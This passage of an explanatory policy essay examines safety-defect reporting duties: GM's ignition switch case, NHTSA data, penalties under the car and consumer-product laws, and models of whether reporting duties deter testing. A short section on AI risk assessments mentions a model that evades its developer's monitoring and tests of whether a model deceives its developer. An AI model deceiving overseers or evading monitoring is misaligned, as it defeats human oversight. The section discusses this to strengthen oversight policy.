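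GM took another 16 months to make a defect determination. One of its committees recommended a recall in December 2013, but the executives who met on December 17 did not agree to report the defect, and they did not meet again until January 31, 2014. GM notified NHTSA on February 7, five working days later. If the deadline ran from GM's own decision, the company reported on time, as Firestone had. But in NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted that it had missed the deadline, so NHTSA did not have to prove in court when the company should have made its determination, which the government had failed to do in the X-car case.

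GM had also trained its staff to avoid certain words. Slides that NHTSA attached to the order advised employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect." They also listed dozens of other expressions to avoid, including "safety," "serious," "deathtrap" and, in a reference to the earlier case, "brakes like an X car." The advice had an ordinary legal motive, since an injured driver's lawyer could use an email calling the car a deathtrap as evidence against GM. But engineers who avoid the words "safety" and "defect" will struggle to get a committee to determine that a defect exists. The order required new training that expressly disavowed the advice.

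GM paid $35 million, or about $16 for each of the 2,190,934 cars in the recall. This was the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. Without that cap, the maximum penalty of $7,000 per vehicle would have come to about $15 billion.

The other terms of the order may have mattered more. The order barred GM from postponing a recall meeting on the grounds that it had not yet found the exact cause of a defect or worked out a repair. For one year, GM also had to send NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering. These lists were hazard reports that GM had to send before it made any defect determination. The general law has never required this of carmakers, and the order applied only to GM.

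Federal prosecutors brought a separate case, and in September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an outside monitor. Prosecutors agreed to drop charges of wire fraud and of concealing facts from NHTSA if GM complied with the agreement for three years. GM admitted that it had hidden the defect from NHTSA from the spring of 2012 until February 2014. Prosecutors charged no individual employees. By then, GM's compensation fund had accepted claims for 124 deaths, compared with the 13 that GM had linked to the switch in early 2014.

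### What NHTSA already had in its files

GM's early-warning reports had given NHTSA several chances to find the defect itself. In 2007 the head of the office that screened such data proposed an investigation of air bags that failed to inflate in Cobalts and similar cars. He had 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. A panel of NHTSA officials rejected the proposal because they saw no clear trend.

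NHTSA had the explanation by 2007, when GM sent it a Wisconsin state trooper's report in answer to a question about a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers in a Cobalt. The trooper wrote that the key seemed to have moved out of the run position before the car hit some trees, and he suggested that this was why the air bags had not inflated. NHTSA's staff reviewed the report but did not connect the key's position with the air bags' failure.

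The Transportation Department's inspector general described this failure in a June 2015 audit of NHTSA's defects office. Many of the problems began with the data. A car may have 15,000 parts, but carmakers had to sort their claims into about two dozen broad categories with little guidance. An ignition switch has no code of its own, so a company could file a claim about a stalled Cobalt under the engine or the electrical system, and one about a crashed Cobalt under air bags. Scattering claims this way could hide a trend, as it did with the van's steering motors. NHTSA did not check whether the data were complete or accurate, and its investigators told the auditors that the counts were of little use.

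The auditors also found that NHTSA had never worked out what results its statistical tests would produce if there were no defects. Suppose an analyst checks 10,000 combinations of model and component every quarter and flags any rate so high that chance would produce it only once in a hundred times. About 100 flags will appear even if every car is sound. An analyst who does not know this cannot tell whether 110 flags are alarming. Some of the people who interpreted the tests had no training in statistics. Drivers' complaints were also poorly screened, with one employee doing the first screening of several hundred a day and setting aside about nine out of ten.

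Critics of the early-warning rule had predicted in 2002 that NHTSA would receive more data than it could handle, and the audit partly supports them. But the trooper's report was a short document about two deaths, not an entry in a table of warranty claims, and people at NHTSA had read it. They did not know enough about how the Cobalt's air bags worked to see why the position of the key mattered, though GM's engineers also took years to see this.

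NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. It adopted a system in which staff decide what to investigate by scoring each possible defect on the severity of the hazard and the frequency of failures. The inspector general closed the last recommendation in October 2024, more than nine years after making it.

### NHTSA's second thoughts about counting

In 2021 Congress asked NHTSA to evaluate the early-warning data. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023) reversed part of the agency's original reasoning. In 2002 NHTSA had insisted on receiving the number of consumer complaints, over the carmakers' objections. It now ranked the counts of complaints and field reports as the least effective part of the system and considered them a heavy burden on the companies. It found material about particular events most useful, including copies of non-dealer field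 reports, claims for death, injury and property damage, and notices of recalls abroad.

Counts do not show how dangerous the failures are, and they can overstate how many occurred. When a carmaker offers every owner of a model a free preventive repair, the resulting warranty claims look like a surge in failures, and NHTSA's statistical screening often flags them.

The reports on individual incidents also had gaps. When a company reports an injury, it sends little more than the vehicle, the date, the place and the component involved. NHTSA must then write to the company for details. In 2021 it did so for every fatal incident but for only 18 percent of the injuries. If a company has not finished its own investigation when the letter arrives, it can send an incomplete answer. Similarly, the New York Times reported in 2014 that GM had told NHTSA after some fatal Cobalt crashes that it had not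 assessed the cause.

NHTSA proposed 24 changes. Companies would report claims and field reports every month instead of every quarter, and would describe each property damage claim instead of just counting it. They would provide vehicle identification numbers, report on cars up to 15 years old instead of ten, and use new codes for the batteries of electric cars. They would also send NHTSA the full reports from dealers, which they now only count.

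The most ambitious proposal would require certain companies to send NHTSA a list every two months of the safety problems they were evaluating internally, similar to the monthly list in GM's consent order. NHTSA justified the proposal by noting that, even after all its other changes, it would receive less than 10 percent of the records, excluding claims of harm, in which a carmaker might first notice a defect. Collecting the rest would be expensive, and NHTSA could not read it all. Asking companies which problems already concern their engineers would be much cheaper.

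Requiring a company to list its open questions could also lead it to open fewer inquiries. The rule would need to cover informal evaluations, and NHTSA would have to check company files occasionally to see whether companies were reporting honestly. Carmakers have not had to face this problem so far. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025), the agency sought permission to keep collecting the same information for another three years.

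### Claims that never reached the tables

In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million for leaving claims out of its early-warning reports. NHTSA imposed the maximum penalty of $35 million for Honda's failure to report 1,729 claims and notices of death or injury between 2003 and 2014, and another $35 million for omitting warranty claims and claims under customer satisfaction campaigns.

Honda blamed mistakes in data entry and computer programming, and too narrow a reading of what counts as a written notice. This is plausible, because a carmaker trying to hide a defect would have little reason to omit claims about every part of every model for 11 years. But an employee noticed a problem in 2011, NHTSA raised one with the company in early 2012, and Honda did not begin a full outside audit until September 2014. Eight of the missing claims concerned Takata air bag inflators, which could explode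 and spray metal at the driver, though NHTSA had heard about those eight in other ways.

Fiat Chrysler agreed to a $70 million penalty that December. NHTSA called the company's under-reporting of deaths, injuries and other data significant but, unlike in Honda's case, did not announce a total. The agency traced the omissions to Fiat Chrysler's electronic reporting system, which coded some records wrongly and did not account for changes to the company's brand names. NHTSA had tried to prevent a similar problem in 2009 by telling carmakers to use the same model names every quarter. Fiat Chrysler had already agreed in July to a penalty of up to $105 million for mishandling recalls.

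Ford's consent order of November 2024 concerned the duty to report defects. NHTSA found that Ford had been too slow to recall cars with faulty rearview cameras and had given the agency inaccurate or incomplete information about recalls. Ford had recalled about 620,000 vehicles over the cameras in 2020. Of the $165 million penalty, Ford had to pay $65 million at once and spend $45 million on better data analysis and a laboratory for testing electronic parts. It would owe the remaining $55 million if it broke the order's terms. The order also required Ford to hire an independent monitor and to check whether its recalls over the previous three years had covered enough vehicles.

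NHTSA still depends on outsiders to find some of the gaps in manufacturers' reports. When it invited comments on its data collection in 2024, a member of the public, Eric Hein, listed fatal trailer crashes that he thought manufacturers should have reported. NHTSA rejected most of his examples, usually because the trailer was too old or because it found no sign of a claim against the manufacturer. But it found one crash that a manufacturer apparently should have reported, and it confirmed that another trailer company had failed to send its production figures and counts for several quarters. NHTSA receives reports from only about 273 companies a year, so it should notice when one of them stops sending its quarterly tables.

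NHTSA usually handles an isolated omission by having the company correct it and explain how it will avoid another. It reserves formal investigations for patterns and serious violations. This is sensible, because honest companies would be less willing to report their own mistakes if each one led to a large fine.

### Paying employees to report

Company insiders often have safety information that NHTSA lacks. In December 2015 Congress authorized awards for employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers who report serious safety violations. If their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, NHTSA can give them between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects. An employee must normally have tried the company's internal reporting system first, if it protects people from retaliation. Exceptions include employees who reasonably expect retaliation anyway.

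Kim Gwang-ho, a quality engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, flew to Washington in August 2016 with documents about engines that could seize or catch fire. He told NHTSA that Hyundai was not dealing with the defect properly. Hyundai fired him that November and accused him of leaking company secrets. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties worth a combined $210 million because NHTSA had found that they recalled 1.6 million vehicles too late and gave it inaccurate information. They paid $81 million of this in cash. In November 2021 NHTSA gave Kim its first whistleblower award, more than $24 million, which was the maximum 30 percent of that cash.

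Kim's award shows how large a reward can be, but few engineers would find his experience encouraging. He lost his career within three months and waited five years for the money, without knowing whether he would get any. NHTSA did not finish its rules for the program until December 2024, though Congress had told it to do so within 18 months. An award also depends on the size of the penalty. Under the same terms, someone at GM who exposed the ignition switch defect could have received 30 percent of the $35 million civil penalty, or $10.5 million, but no such award existed during the years GM stayed silent.

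Employees are especially useful to NHTSA because they can tell it which engine, test and meeting to ask about.

### The rule for household products

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which dates from 1972, applies to toys, heaters, treadmills and most other things that people use at home. Companies report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The section was one of the models for the chemical rule, Section 8(e), and shares much of its wording:

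| | Chemicals, section 8(e) | Consumer products, section 15(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers, importers, processors and distributors | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers |
| Strength of evidence | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" | The same words |
| Danger | "Substantial risk of injury to health or the environment" | A defect that "could create a substantial product hazard," or "an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death" |
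| Deadline | "Immediately," now meaning 30 calendar days | "Immediately," meaning 24 hours |
| Exception | The company actually knows that EPA has been adequately informed | The same, for the CPSC |

Companies must also report products that break certain safety standards.

The main kind of substantial product hazard is a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. By law, the CPSC must consider the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products on the market and the severity of the risk. Even one defective product can be enough if the injury would be serious. The word "could" broadens the duty, because a company must report a defect that might create such a hazard without first deciding that it does.

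Section 15(b) is narrower than Section 8(e) in another respect. A maker of household goods may consider how useful a product is when deciding whether it has a defect, while a chemical company may not consider usefulness when deciding whether to report. A kitchen knife can cut off a fingertip, but it has to be sharp to do its job, so the sharpness is not a defect. A handle that comes loose may be a defect. Some allowance of this kind is unavoidable for household goods, though it gives a reluctant company another point to dispute.

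The 24-hour deadline is the shortest described so far, but a company unsure what its information means may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The CPSC treats a company as having the information once it reaches an employee who can appreciate its significance, which is also EPA's test. It also treats the company as knowing whatever it would have learned by looking into its complaints with due care. It expects the information to reach the person responsible for reporting within five working days.

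In the electric-blanket example, the technician wrote up the charred samples on Tuesday, March 3. Under the CPSC's rule, the news should reach the responsible official by March 10. An investigation of ten working days would end on March 24, and the report would be due on March 25. The company could not wait for its safety committee to vote on June 9, and most of the investigation period would have passed by the time the chief engineer read the results on March 20. The car rule does not impute knowledge to a company in this way. Under the CPSC's version, GM's time to report would have started running well before its executives met to vote.

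### Gree: two executives in prison

For decades the CPSC enforced the rule only through civil penalties against companies. According to Jones Day's *Landmark Enforcement Under US CPSA Leads to Sentencing of Corporate Executives* (2025), amendments in 2008 allowed criminal sanctions for late reporting against companies and against any director, officer or agent who knowingly and willfully authorizes it. The first executives imprisoned for late reporting were in the business of selling dehumidifiers.

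Gree USA, based in California, imported the dehumidifiers from its Chinese parent group. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025) traces the case to July 2012, when a customer sent the company a video of a burning dehumidifier. Charley Loh, the chief executive, and Simon Chu, the chief administrative officer, both received it, and Chu had the plastic tested the following month. By September they had several reports that the machines could catch fire, and they knew they had to tell the CPSC immediately. They did not report the danger for at least six months and kept selling the machines, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. The recall notices, which also cover dehumidifiers from other sellers, eventually linked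 the machines to more than 450 fires.

The companies paid first. Gree agreed to a $15.45 million civil penalty in 2016 (Arnold & Porter, *Benchmark Product Safety Case*, 2025). In 2021, three Gree companies reached a $91 million criminal settlement that included restitution for victims. Gree USA pleaded guilty, and a court fined it $500,000 in April 2023. Its Chinese parent got a deferred prosecution agreement, as GM had.

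In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted Loh and Chu of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the CPSC. The Justice Department's *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers* notes that the jury acquitted them of wire fraud. On June 16, 2025, Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38. She rejected both the prosecutors' request for up to ten years and the defense's request for probation. Courthouse News reports that she thought the two men had put their own finances above their customers' safety. A defense lawyer complained that the Chinese parent company got a deal while its American executives went to prison.

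Chu appealed his conviction and sentence eight days later, according to Capriel's *Landmark Product Safety Conviction Faces 9th Circ. Appeal* (2025). Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) reports that both men appealed, but Jones Day mentions only one appeal. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The lawyer's complaint has some merit, because the parent company made the machines and sold many more of them than Loh and Chu did. But the two men had received the video, knew of the test results and kept selling. Prosecutors can rarely connect evidence of danger so directly to the person who decided not to report it. At GM, the knowledge was spread among engineers, investigators, lawyers and executives, any of whom could claim to have thought that somebody else was handling it.

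### Johnson Health Tech: a third penalty

Between March 2018 and October 2022, Johnson Health Tech received at least 874 reports that one of its treadmills had sped up, slowed down or stopped by itself. At least 71 of the reports described injuries. The company changed how it made the treadmill in February and September 2021, but incidents continued. The law required the company to report the problem immediately, but it did not. It recalled the treadmill with the CPSC in October 2022.

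In August 2026 the company agreed to pay $16.875 million, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). The CPSC accepted the settlement provisionally, subject to public comment. The penalty is just below the $17.15 million cap for a related series of violations. It equals about $19,000 for each of the 874 reports the company had received, though the law required the company to file only one report about the defect.

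By February 2021 Johnson had thought the problem serious enough to change production, but people were still running on the treadmills it had already sold. GM had likewise introduced a stronger ignition switch while cars with the old one were still on the road. A design change that follows a run of complaints is good evidence that somebody in the company understood them. Regulators could reasonably ask about such changes more often, though the law should not discourage a company from improving its product without admitting that the old version was dangerous.

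It was also the company's third penalty for failing to report. Johnson and a related importer had paid $500,000 over faulty treadmill controls (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Co. and Horizon Fitness Inc. to Pay $500,000 Penalty*). Ten years later, Johnson paid $3 million over elliptical machines and similar trainers (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Agrees to Pay $3 Million Civil Penalty*, 2015). The complaints behind the latest case began less than three years after the second penalty.

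In *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, Feldman (2026) wrote that the CPSC seeks other remedies where fines alone are not enough to change a company's behavior. Johnson must create a permanent post for a product-safety official who makes recommendations about reporting. For three years it must also audit itself annually and send the CPSC sworn reports on its compliance.

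### When silence is cheaper

Most of these penalties look large in a headline but are small next to the companies' sales:

| Case | Penalty | Annual sales, roughly | Time to sell that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, civil, 2014 | $35 million | $156 billion | 2 hours |
| GM, criminal, 2015 | $900 million | $152 billion | 52 hours |
| Honda, 2015 | $70 million | $120 billion | 5 hours |
| Fiat Chrysler, December 2015 | $70 million | $123 billion | 5 hours |
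| Ford, 2024, paid at once | $65 million | $185 billion | 3 hours |

The cost of a recall is a better yardstick for a penalty than sales, which only roughly measure what a company can afford. Suppose repairing each of GM's 2.19 million cars would have cost $100. If GM reported the defect, it would pay $100 a car. If it stayed silent and NHTSA found out, it would pay for the repairs and the penalty. With only the civil penalty of $16 a car, silence would be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery was above 86 percent. Adding the criminal settlement raises the penalty to $427 a car, and silence would then be cheaper only if the chance of discovery was below 19 percent.

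The criminal case therefore made a real difference, but GM could not have predicted it. By Friedman's count, NHTSA had fined six carmakers a total of only $124.5 million in the five years to May 2014. In December 2015, Congress raised the cap for a related series of violations from $35 million to $105 million. At the new cap, the civil penalty in the example would be $48 a car, and silence would still be cheaper if the chance of discovery was below about two in three.

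The example leaves out lawsuits, which can cost more than any fine. GM's compensation fund alone paid out about $595 million. Early reporting would have reduced that sum by preventing some of the deaths, but earlier victims would also have learned whom to sue.

Companies also cannot easily predict penalties. Peloton, whose treadmills could pull children underneath, paid $19.065 million. The CPSC explained that the total exceeded the cap for a single violation because the company had both failed to report incidents and sold recalled machines. Six months earlier, Vornado had settled for $7.5 million over a failure to report that also involved deaths and a similar number of incidents. *Peloton to Pay $19M for Recall Failures* quotes Feldman, then an ordinary commissioner, calling Vornado's penalty "woefully inadequate" for a repeat offender.

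The chance of discovery probably matters more than any of these sums. A lawsuit exposed GM's defect after an engineer working for a dead driver's family took apart an old switch and a new one with the same part number and found that they differed. A lawyer had also exposed DuPont through a lawsuit, and an employee exposed Hyundai. Lawsuits are slow and begin only after somebody has been hurt. Whistleblowers can act sooner, so offering them financial awards is a better policy than raising the maximum fine again, at least while the chance of discovery is low. The consumer-product law protects employees from retaliation but offers no awards.

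The threat of prison gives managers a personal reason to report, because they cannot pass a sentence on to shareholders. Loh and Chu were fined only $12,000 and $5,000, and their case is memorable because they were also sentenced to prison. The CPSC has kept up some pressure since then. Its list of 2025 accomplishments includes a guilty plea for failing to report portable air conditioners linked to more than 40 fires and a death.

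But the threat of prison is most credible in a small company, where one or two people receive the complaints and decide what to do about them. The sentences also came almost 13 years after the video of the burning dehumidifier. A manager at a large carmaker could look at both cases and conclude that he is safest if nobody sends him evidence of a defect. The CPSC's rule on imputed knowledge addresses this problem for a company's civil penalties, but not for prison, because prosecutors must prove that the manager himself knew.

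Penalties also do little when a company has not understood its own data. Honda seems to have lost track of most of its claims through carelessness, and GM's engineers spent years failing to connect the key with the air bags. A larger fine might have persuaded both companies to spend more on examining their data. The consent orders directly required GM to analyze its warranty claims better and Ford to build a laboratory, but only after the companies had been caught.

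## Does a duty to report discourage testing? The debate since 2004

Section 8(e), the car-defect law and section 15(b) all require a firm to report what it learns about a danger, but none of them requires it to run a test. A firm that would have to report a bad result may therefore prefer not to test. If enough firms make that choice, a reporting duty could leave both the government and the firms knowing less than before.

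Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, made a broad version of this argument about environmental law. She starts from the "tragedy of the commons," in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding cows. In her version, the pasture's managers don't know whether it holds 12 cows or 120. The herders know more but don't want to share what they know, and they insist that the cows are fertilizing the grass.

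Wagner argues that the law gives polluters and manufacturers little reason to study the harm they do. Most have no duty to study it, and a company that finds harm is more likely to face fines and new restrictions than praise. EPA usually needs evidence before it can regulate, so a company that produces none also makes regulation less likely. She objects to the lack of a duty to do research at least as much as to the consequences for companies that volunteer their results.

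### When a test stops paying for itself

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that its new electric blanket is hazardous. If the blanket is hazardous and the firm sells it unchanged, lawsuits will cost the firm $40 million. A $2 million test would reveal any hazard, which the firm could then fix for $10 million.

With no duty to report, testing costs the firm $3 million on average, because the test costs $2 million and there is a 1 in 10 chance of paying $10 million for the fix. Not testing costs $4 million on average, because there is a 1 in 10 chance of paying $40 million. The firm therefore tests and quietly fixes any hazard it finds.

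Now suppose the firm must report any hazard it finds, and a report would cost it another $25 million in lost sales and legal trouble. Testing now costs $5.5 million on average. Not testing still costs $4 million, because the firm has no findings to report. The firm stops testing, so the agency gets no report and customers face a 1 in 10 chance of a hazard that the firm would otherwise have fixed.

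The result depends on how suspicious the firm already is. If $p$ is the probability of a hazard, the firm subject to the duty tests only if

$$2 + p(10 + 25) < 40p,$$

which means that $p$ must be above 40 percent. Without the duty, it would test at anything above about 7 percent. The duty therefore changes the behavior of firms with moderate suspicions, while a firm that thinks the odds are even still tests. If a report cost $30 million or more, no firm would test, however suspicious it was, because reporting and fixing a hazard would cost at least as much as the lawsuits.

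The firm could also test, fix the hazard and break the law by not reporting it. If the expected penalty for concealing a hazard is $5 million, testing costs the firm $3.5 million and it goes ahead. If the agency triples the expected penalty to $15 million, testing costs $4.5 million and the firm stops testing. Raising the penalty further would not produce a report either, because the firm would have no finding to report.

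Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, found the same trade-off in a more general model. Stricter enforcement reduces concealment but also testing, including tests whose results the firm would have reported honestly. They conclude that the best policy may tolerate some concealment, and that closer monitoring can do harm even if it costs the agency nothing.

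The blanket example favors the objection, though, because the firm's quiet fix removes the whole danger. If the firm had already sold blankets with the same wiring, fixing the new ones would not help people who owned the old ones.

### What the economic models assume

Economists had studied the problem long before Wagner wrote. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, assumed that testing was free. The earlier example of blankets worth $100, $50 and $30 shows how a duty to disclose can discourage even a free test.

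Suppose a third of the sellers have each kind, but no seller knows which it has until it tests. With no duty to disclose, buyers suspect that a silent seller has run the free test and is hiding the result. They pay it only $30, so sellers test and publish. If there is a duty and everyone obeys it, a silent seller must be one that has not tested, and buyers pay it the average, $60. A seller that tests will get $100, $50 or $30, which also averages $60. It therefore gains nothing by testing, and would not test if doing so cost even a dollar.

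Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that can be used to raise a product's value from information that only reveals that value earlier. A seller who tests a blanket only to justify a $100 price does not make any blanket safer. In Shavell's model, sellers who may withhold their results spend too much on tests, and a duty to disclose is socially desirable.

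This conclusion holds only if the seller has all the bargaining power and so receives the full benefit of testing. Sellers and buyers must also know equally little before the test, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*. In their example, a homeowner suspects that there is water under her foundations. If she must disclose a surveyor's report, she may decide not to hire a surveyor, so that buyers will treat her house like any other. Owners with less to worry about hire surveyors to set their houses apart. The duty therefore discourages some of the surveys that would have been most useful.

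The blanket maker does the opposite and tests when its suspicions are strong, because it will face lawsuits after the sale. Even for houses, Bar-Gill and Porat find that the duty works better than allowing silence in their basic model, because a buyer can't repair damage that the seller has concealed. Allowing silence can work better only when they add complications, such as surveys that cost some owners more than others.

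Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, come closest to the problem of dangerous products. They assume that a firm does not know its product's risk unless it tests, that it can prove the result, and that consumers cannot tell whether a silent firm has tested. They first suppose that the firm pays nothing for the harm its product does. More firms then test under voluntary disclosure, which lets them hide bad results, but either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society.

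The argument for letting firms stay silent is that a firm usually gains less from a test than society does. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm gains exactly half as much. Under a duty to disclose, a test worth $6 million to society would then earn the firm only $3 million, so the firm would not pay $4 million for it. Letting firms hide bad results makes testing more profitable, which partly closes this gap.

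But the benefit is more good news, because firms publish only the results that help them. This is useful to shoppers, but section 8(e) exists to obtain the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell also study disclosure to consumers, whereas the people a chemical harms may never have bought it. Their model gives a good reason to worry that a duty to report discourages testing, but it does not show that firms should be free to keep dangers from a regulator.

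### Did firms test less?

There is little evidence that section 8(e) reduced testing. To measure any effect, a researcher would need to know how many optional studies companies ran before and after 1977, and companies do not publish lists of studies they decided against. The yearly number of notices to EPA roughly tripled after 1991, but companies could have been running fewer tests and reporting more of the results.

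DuPont kept testing for PFOA but did not report what it found. A firm that expects little punishment for concealing risks has no need to avoid learning about them. Weak enforcement may therefore have protected some testing, but that is a poor reason to keep enforcement weak.

There is better evidence that companies avoided reviewing studies they already had. Many searched their old files only after the 1991 amnesty capped the penalties. The size of the penalties evidently mattered to them, though EPA's threat to pursue companies that did not join the amnesty may have mattered too, and reading an old study is much cheaper than commissioning a new one.

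Wagner documents large gaps in knowledge of pollution and chemicals. She cites a 1990 report by Congress's auditors, who wrote in its title that EPA's chemical testing program "has made little progress." But these gaps would exist even if section 8(e) had never discouraged any testing, because the law did not require most of the missing studies.

Drugs are different because a company cannot sell a new one in the United States without testing it. If the same rule applied in the blanket example, a firm that skipped the test would lose the whole product, so a report that cost it $25 million would not deter it from testing. Pesticide makers are in a similar position. Wagner notes that they must run prescribed toxicity tests to get or keep their products on the market. Makers of most industrial chemicals had no such requirement, and until Congress changed the law in 2016, EPA had to write a rule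 before it could order a test.

A reporting duty is therefore much more likely to discourage testing of chemicals than of new drugs. Drug companies would have other reasons to test anyway, so the contrast is imperfect evidence. They can still avoid optional studies once a drug is on sale. Dranove and Jin describe a hypothetical company that limits its research into side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

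### Making the test worthwhile again

Each of the last four rows in the table adds one remedy to the duty to report. Costs are averages in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Testing | Not testing | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 3.0 | 4.0 | Tests |
| Duty to report | 5.5 | 4.0 | Does not test |
| Duty, and the law requires the test | 5.5 | Illegal | Tests |
| Duty, and not testing brings an expected penalty of 2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | Tests |
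| Duty, and strict liability raises the cost of a hazard from 40 to 60 | 5.5 | 6.0 | Tests |
| Duty, and legal protection cuts the cost of a report from 25 to 8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | Tests |

Requiring the test is the most direct remedy, but the regulator has to know which test to require. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of bicycle makers, who must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the cables last. The blanket maker would also look for the weakest test the rule allowed, and would pay up to $1.5 million for one that was certain to find nothing.

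A penalty for not testing has to cost the firm more than $1.5 million on average. If the agency catches one untested product in ten, the fine must exceed $15 million. A court could instead wait until a hazardous blanket burned someone and then add more than $15 million to the damages because the firm had not tested. This would deter the firm equally well without anyone having to inspect the makers of safe blankets. The added damages would be fair only if a test could have found the danger. Wagner's earlier article, *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, separates preventable uncertainty, which testing could resolve, from questions that science cannot settle.

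Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful. If the blanket's victims currently recover only part of their losses, strict liability could raise the firm's bill, and the firm would test despite the duty if that bill exceeded $55 million. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that customers who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid a product after a bad report, so the firm loses fewer sales. In their model, full compensation makes the duty to disclose irrelevant. If customers can reduce the danger, for example by not folding the blanket, the firm may disclose bad findings voluntarily, because it pays for the burns. All this assumes that victims can identify who harmed them and that the firm has the money to pay.

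Legal protection reduces what a report costs the firm. If reporting costs $10 million, testing and not testing cost the same, and if it costs less, the firm tests. The drug rule's statement that a report is not an admission serves this purpose, as did the capped penalties of 1991. Confidentiality would also help, but customers would then go on buying blankets they might have avoided. Bar-Gill and Porat analyze a compromise in which the seller must disclose only after the sale. This encourages more testing than requiring disclosure before the sale, and the buyer still learns of the problem in time to repair it.

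Liability and customers can also keep firms testing without these remedies. Nine in ten tests of the blanket would find no hazard. If a clean result brought in another $2 million of profit, testing would cost $3.7 million on average, and the firm would test even with the duty. This is most likely where buyers know what to ask for, as a hospital or a large retailer might.

Where liability is weak, a duty to report makes little difference to whether a firm tests. If a hazardous blanket would cost the firm only $8 million because few victims sued, not testing would cost $0.8 million on average. The firm would not spend $2 million on a test, with or without the duty. Wagner's argument for requiring research is strongest in these cases, and abolishing the reporting duty would not lead firms to test.

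Another reply is that the law already punishes deliberate ignorance, for example through EPA's prudent-person standard. But that standard does little against a manager who never hires a laboratory.

### Risk assessments of AI models

The objection came up again over AI developers' assessments of their own models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want laws to require more reporting, including about models that developers have not released. But they warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, a developer has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously.

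Requiring an assessment is not enough if the developer can choose how thorough it is. In the blanket example, suppose a quick assessment costs $1 million and finds half of all hazards, while a thorough one costs $2 million and finds them all. With the duty to report, the developer's average total cost is $4.75 million with the quick assessment and $5.5 million with the thorough one. A developer free to choose would pick the quick one, saving $750,000 but missing half the hazards.

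Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend minimum requirements. They also favor periodic reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has argued that such reports would relieve the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. California already asks developers for regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. Periodic reports help most if developers must also state which tests they ran, because an empty report would then stand out.

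They also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for having looked for problems. Like confidentiality, this would reduce the harm a company risks by reporting. But if an agency learned only that one of five developers had a model that evaded its monitoring, it would not know which one to ask.

AI developers have a commercial reason to run some of these tests. A test of how well a model finds software flaws also measures a skill that customers will pay for, so a reporting duty is unlikely to deter developers from running it. A test of whether the model deceives its own developer has less commercial value, so minimum requirements are most needed for tests of that kind.

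## Reports that came late, bundled or unpublished, 1997 to 2026

When a firm's own tests reveal a danger that it must report, the people who need the information may still wait years for it. The firm may report late, or it may report on time to an agency that files the report where no outsider can read it. The best evidence on both problems comes from medical devices, because the FDA receives more than two million reports on them a year and publishes the dates.

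### How late device reports are

In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (2025), Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues studied the 4,432,548 initial reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to MAUDE, the FDA's public device database, from September 2019 to December 2022. For each report, they counted the days from when the manufacturer said it had learned of the event to when the FDA received the report. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report.

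For example, the maker of the infusion pump that stopped without an alarm heard about the failure on March 10. If its report reached the FDA on October 20, the study would record a delay of 224 days.

About 71 percent of the reports arrived on time, 4.5 percent took 31 to 180 days, and 9.1 percent took longer than that. The other 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates, some of which implied that the manufacturer had reported an event before learning of it. The table uses counts from BMJ Group, the journal's publisher:

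| Type of event | Reports | Shown to be late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

BMJ Group announced that over 1.2 million reports were late, but that figure includes the 685,094 with unusable dates. Some of those were probably late, though nobody can say how many. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent of those on low-risk devices.

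Most companies seem able to meet the deadline. Schneider (2025) reports in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* that Becton Dickinson sent 25.2 percent of all the late reports, Medtronic 19.5 percent and Dentsply 10.1 percent, the three largest shares. Thirteen devices accounted for more than half of the late reports.

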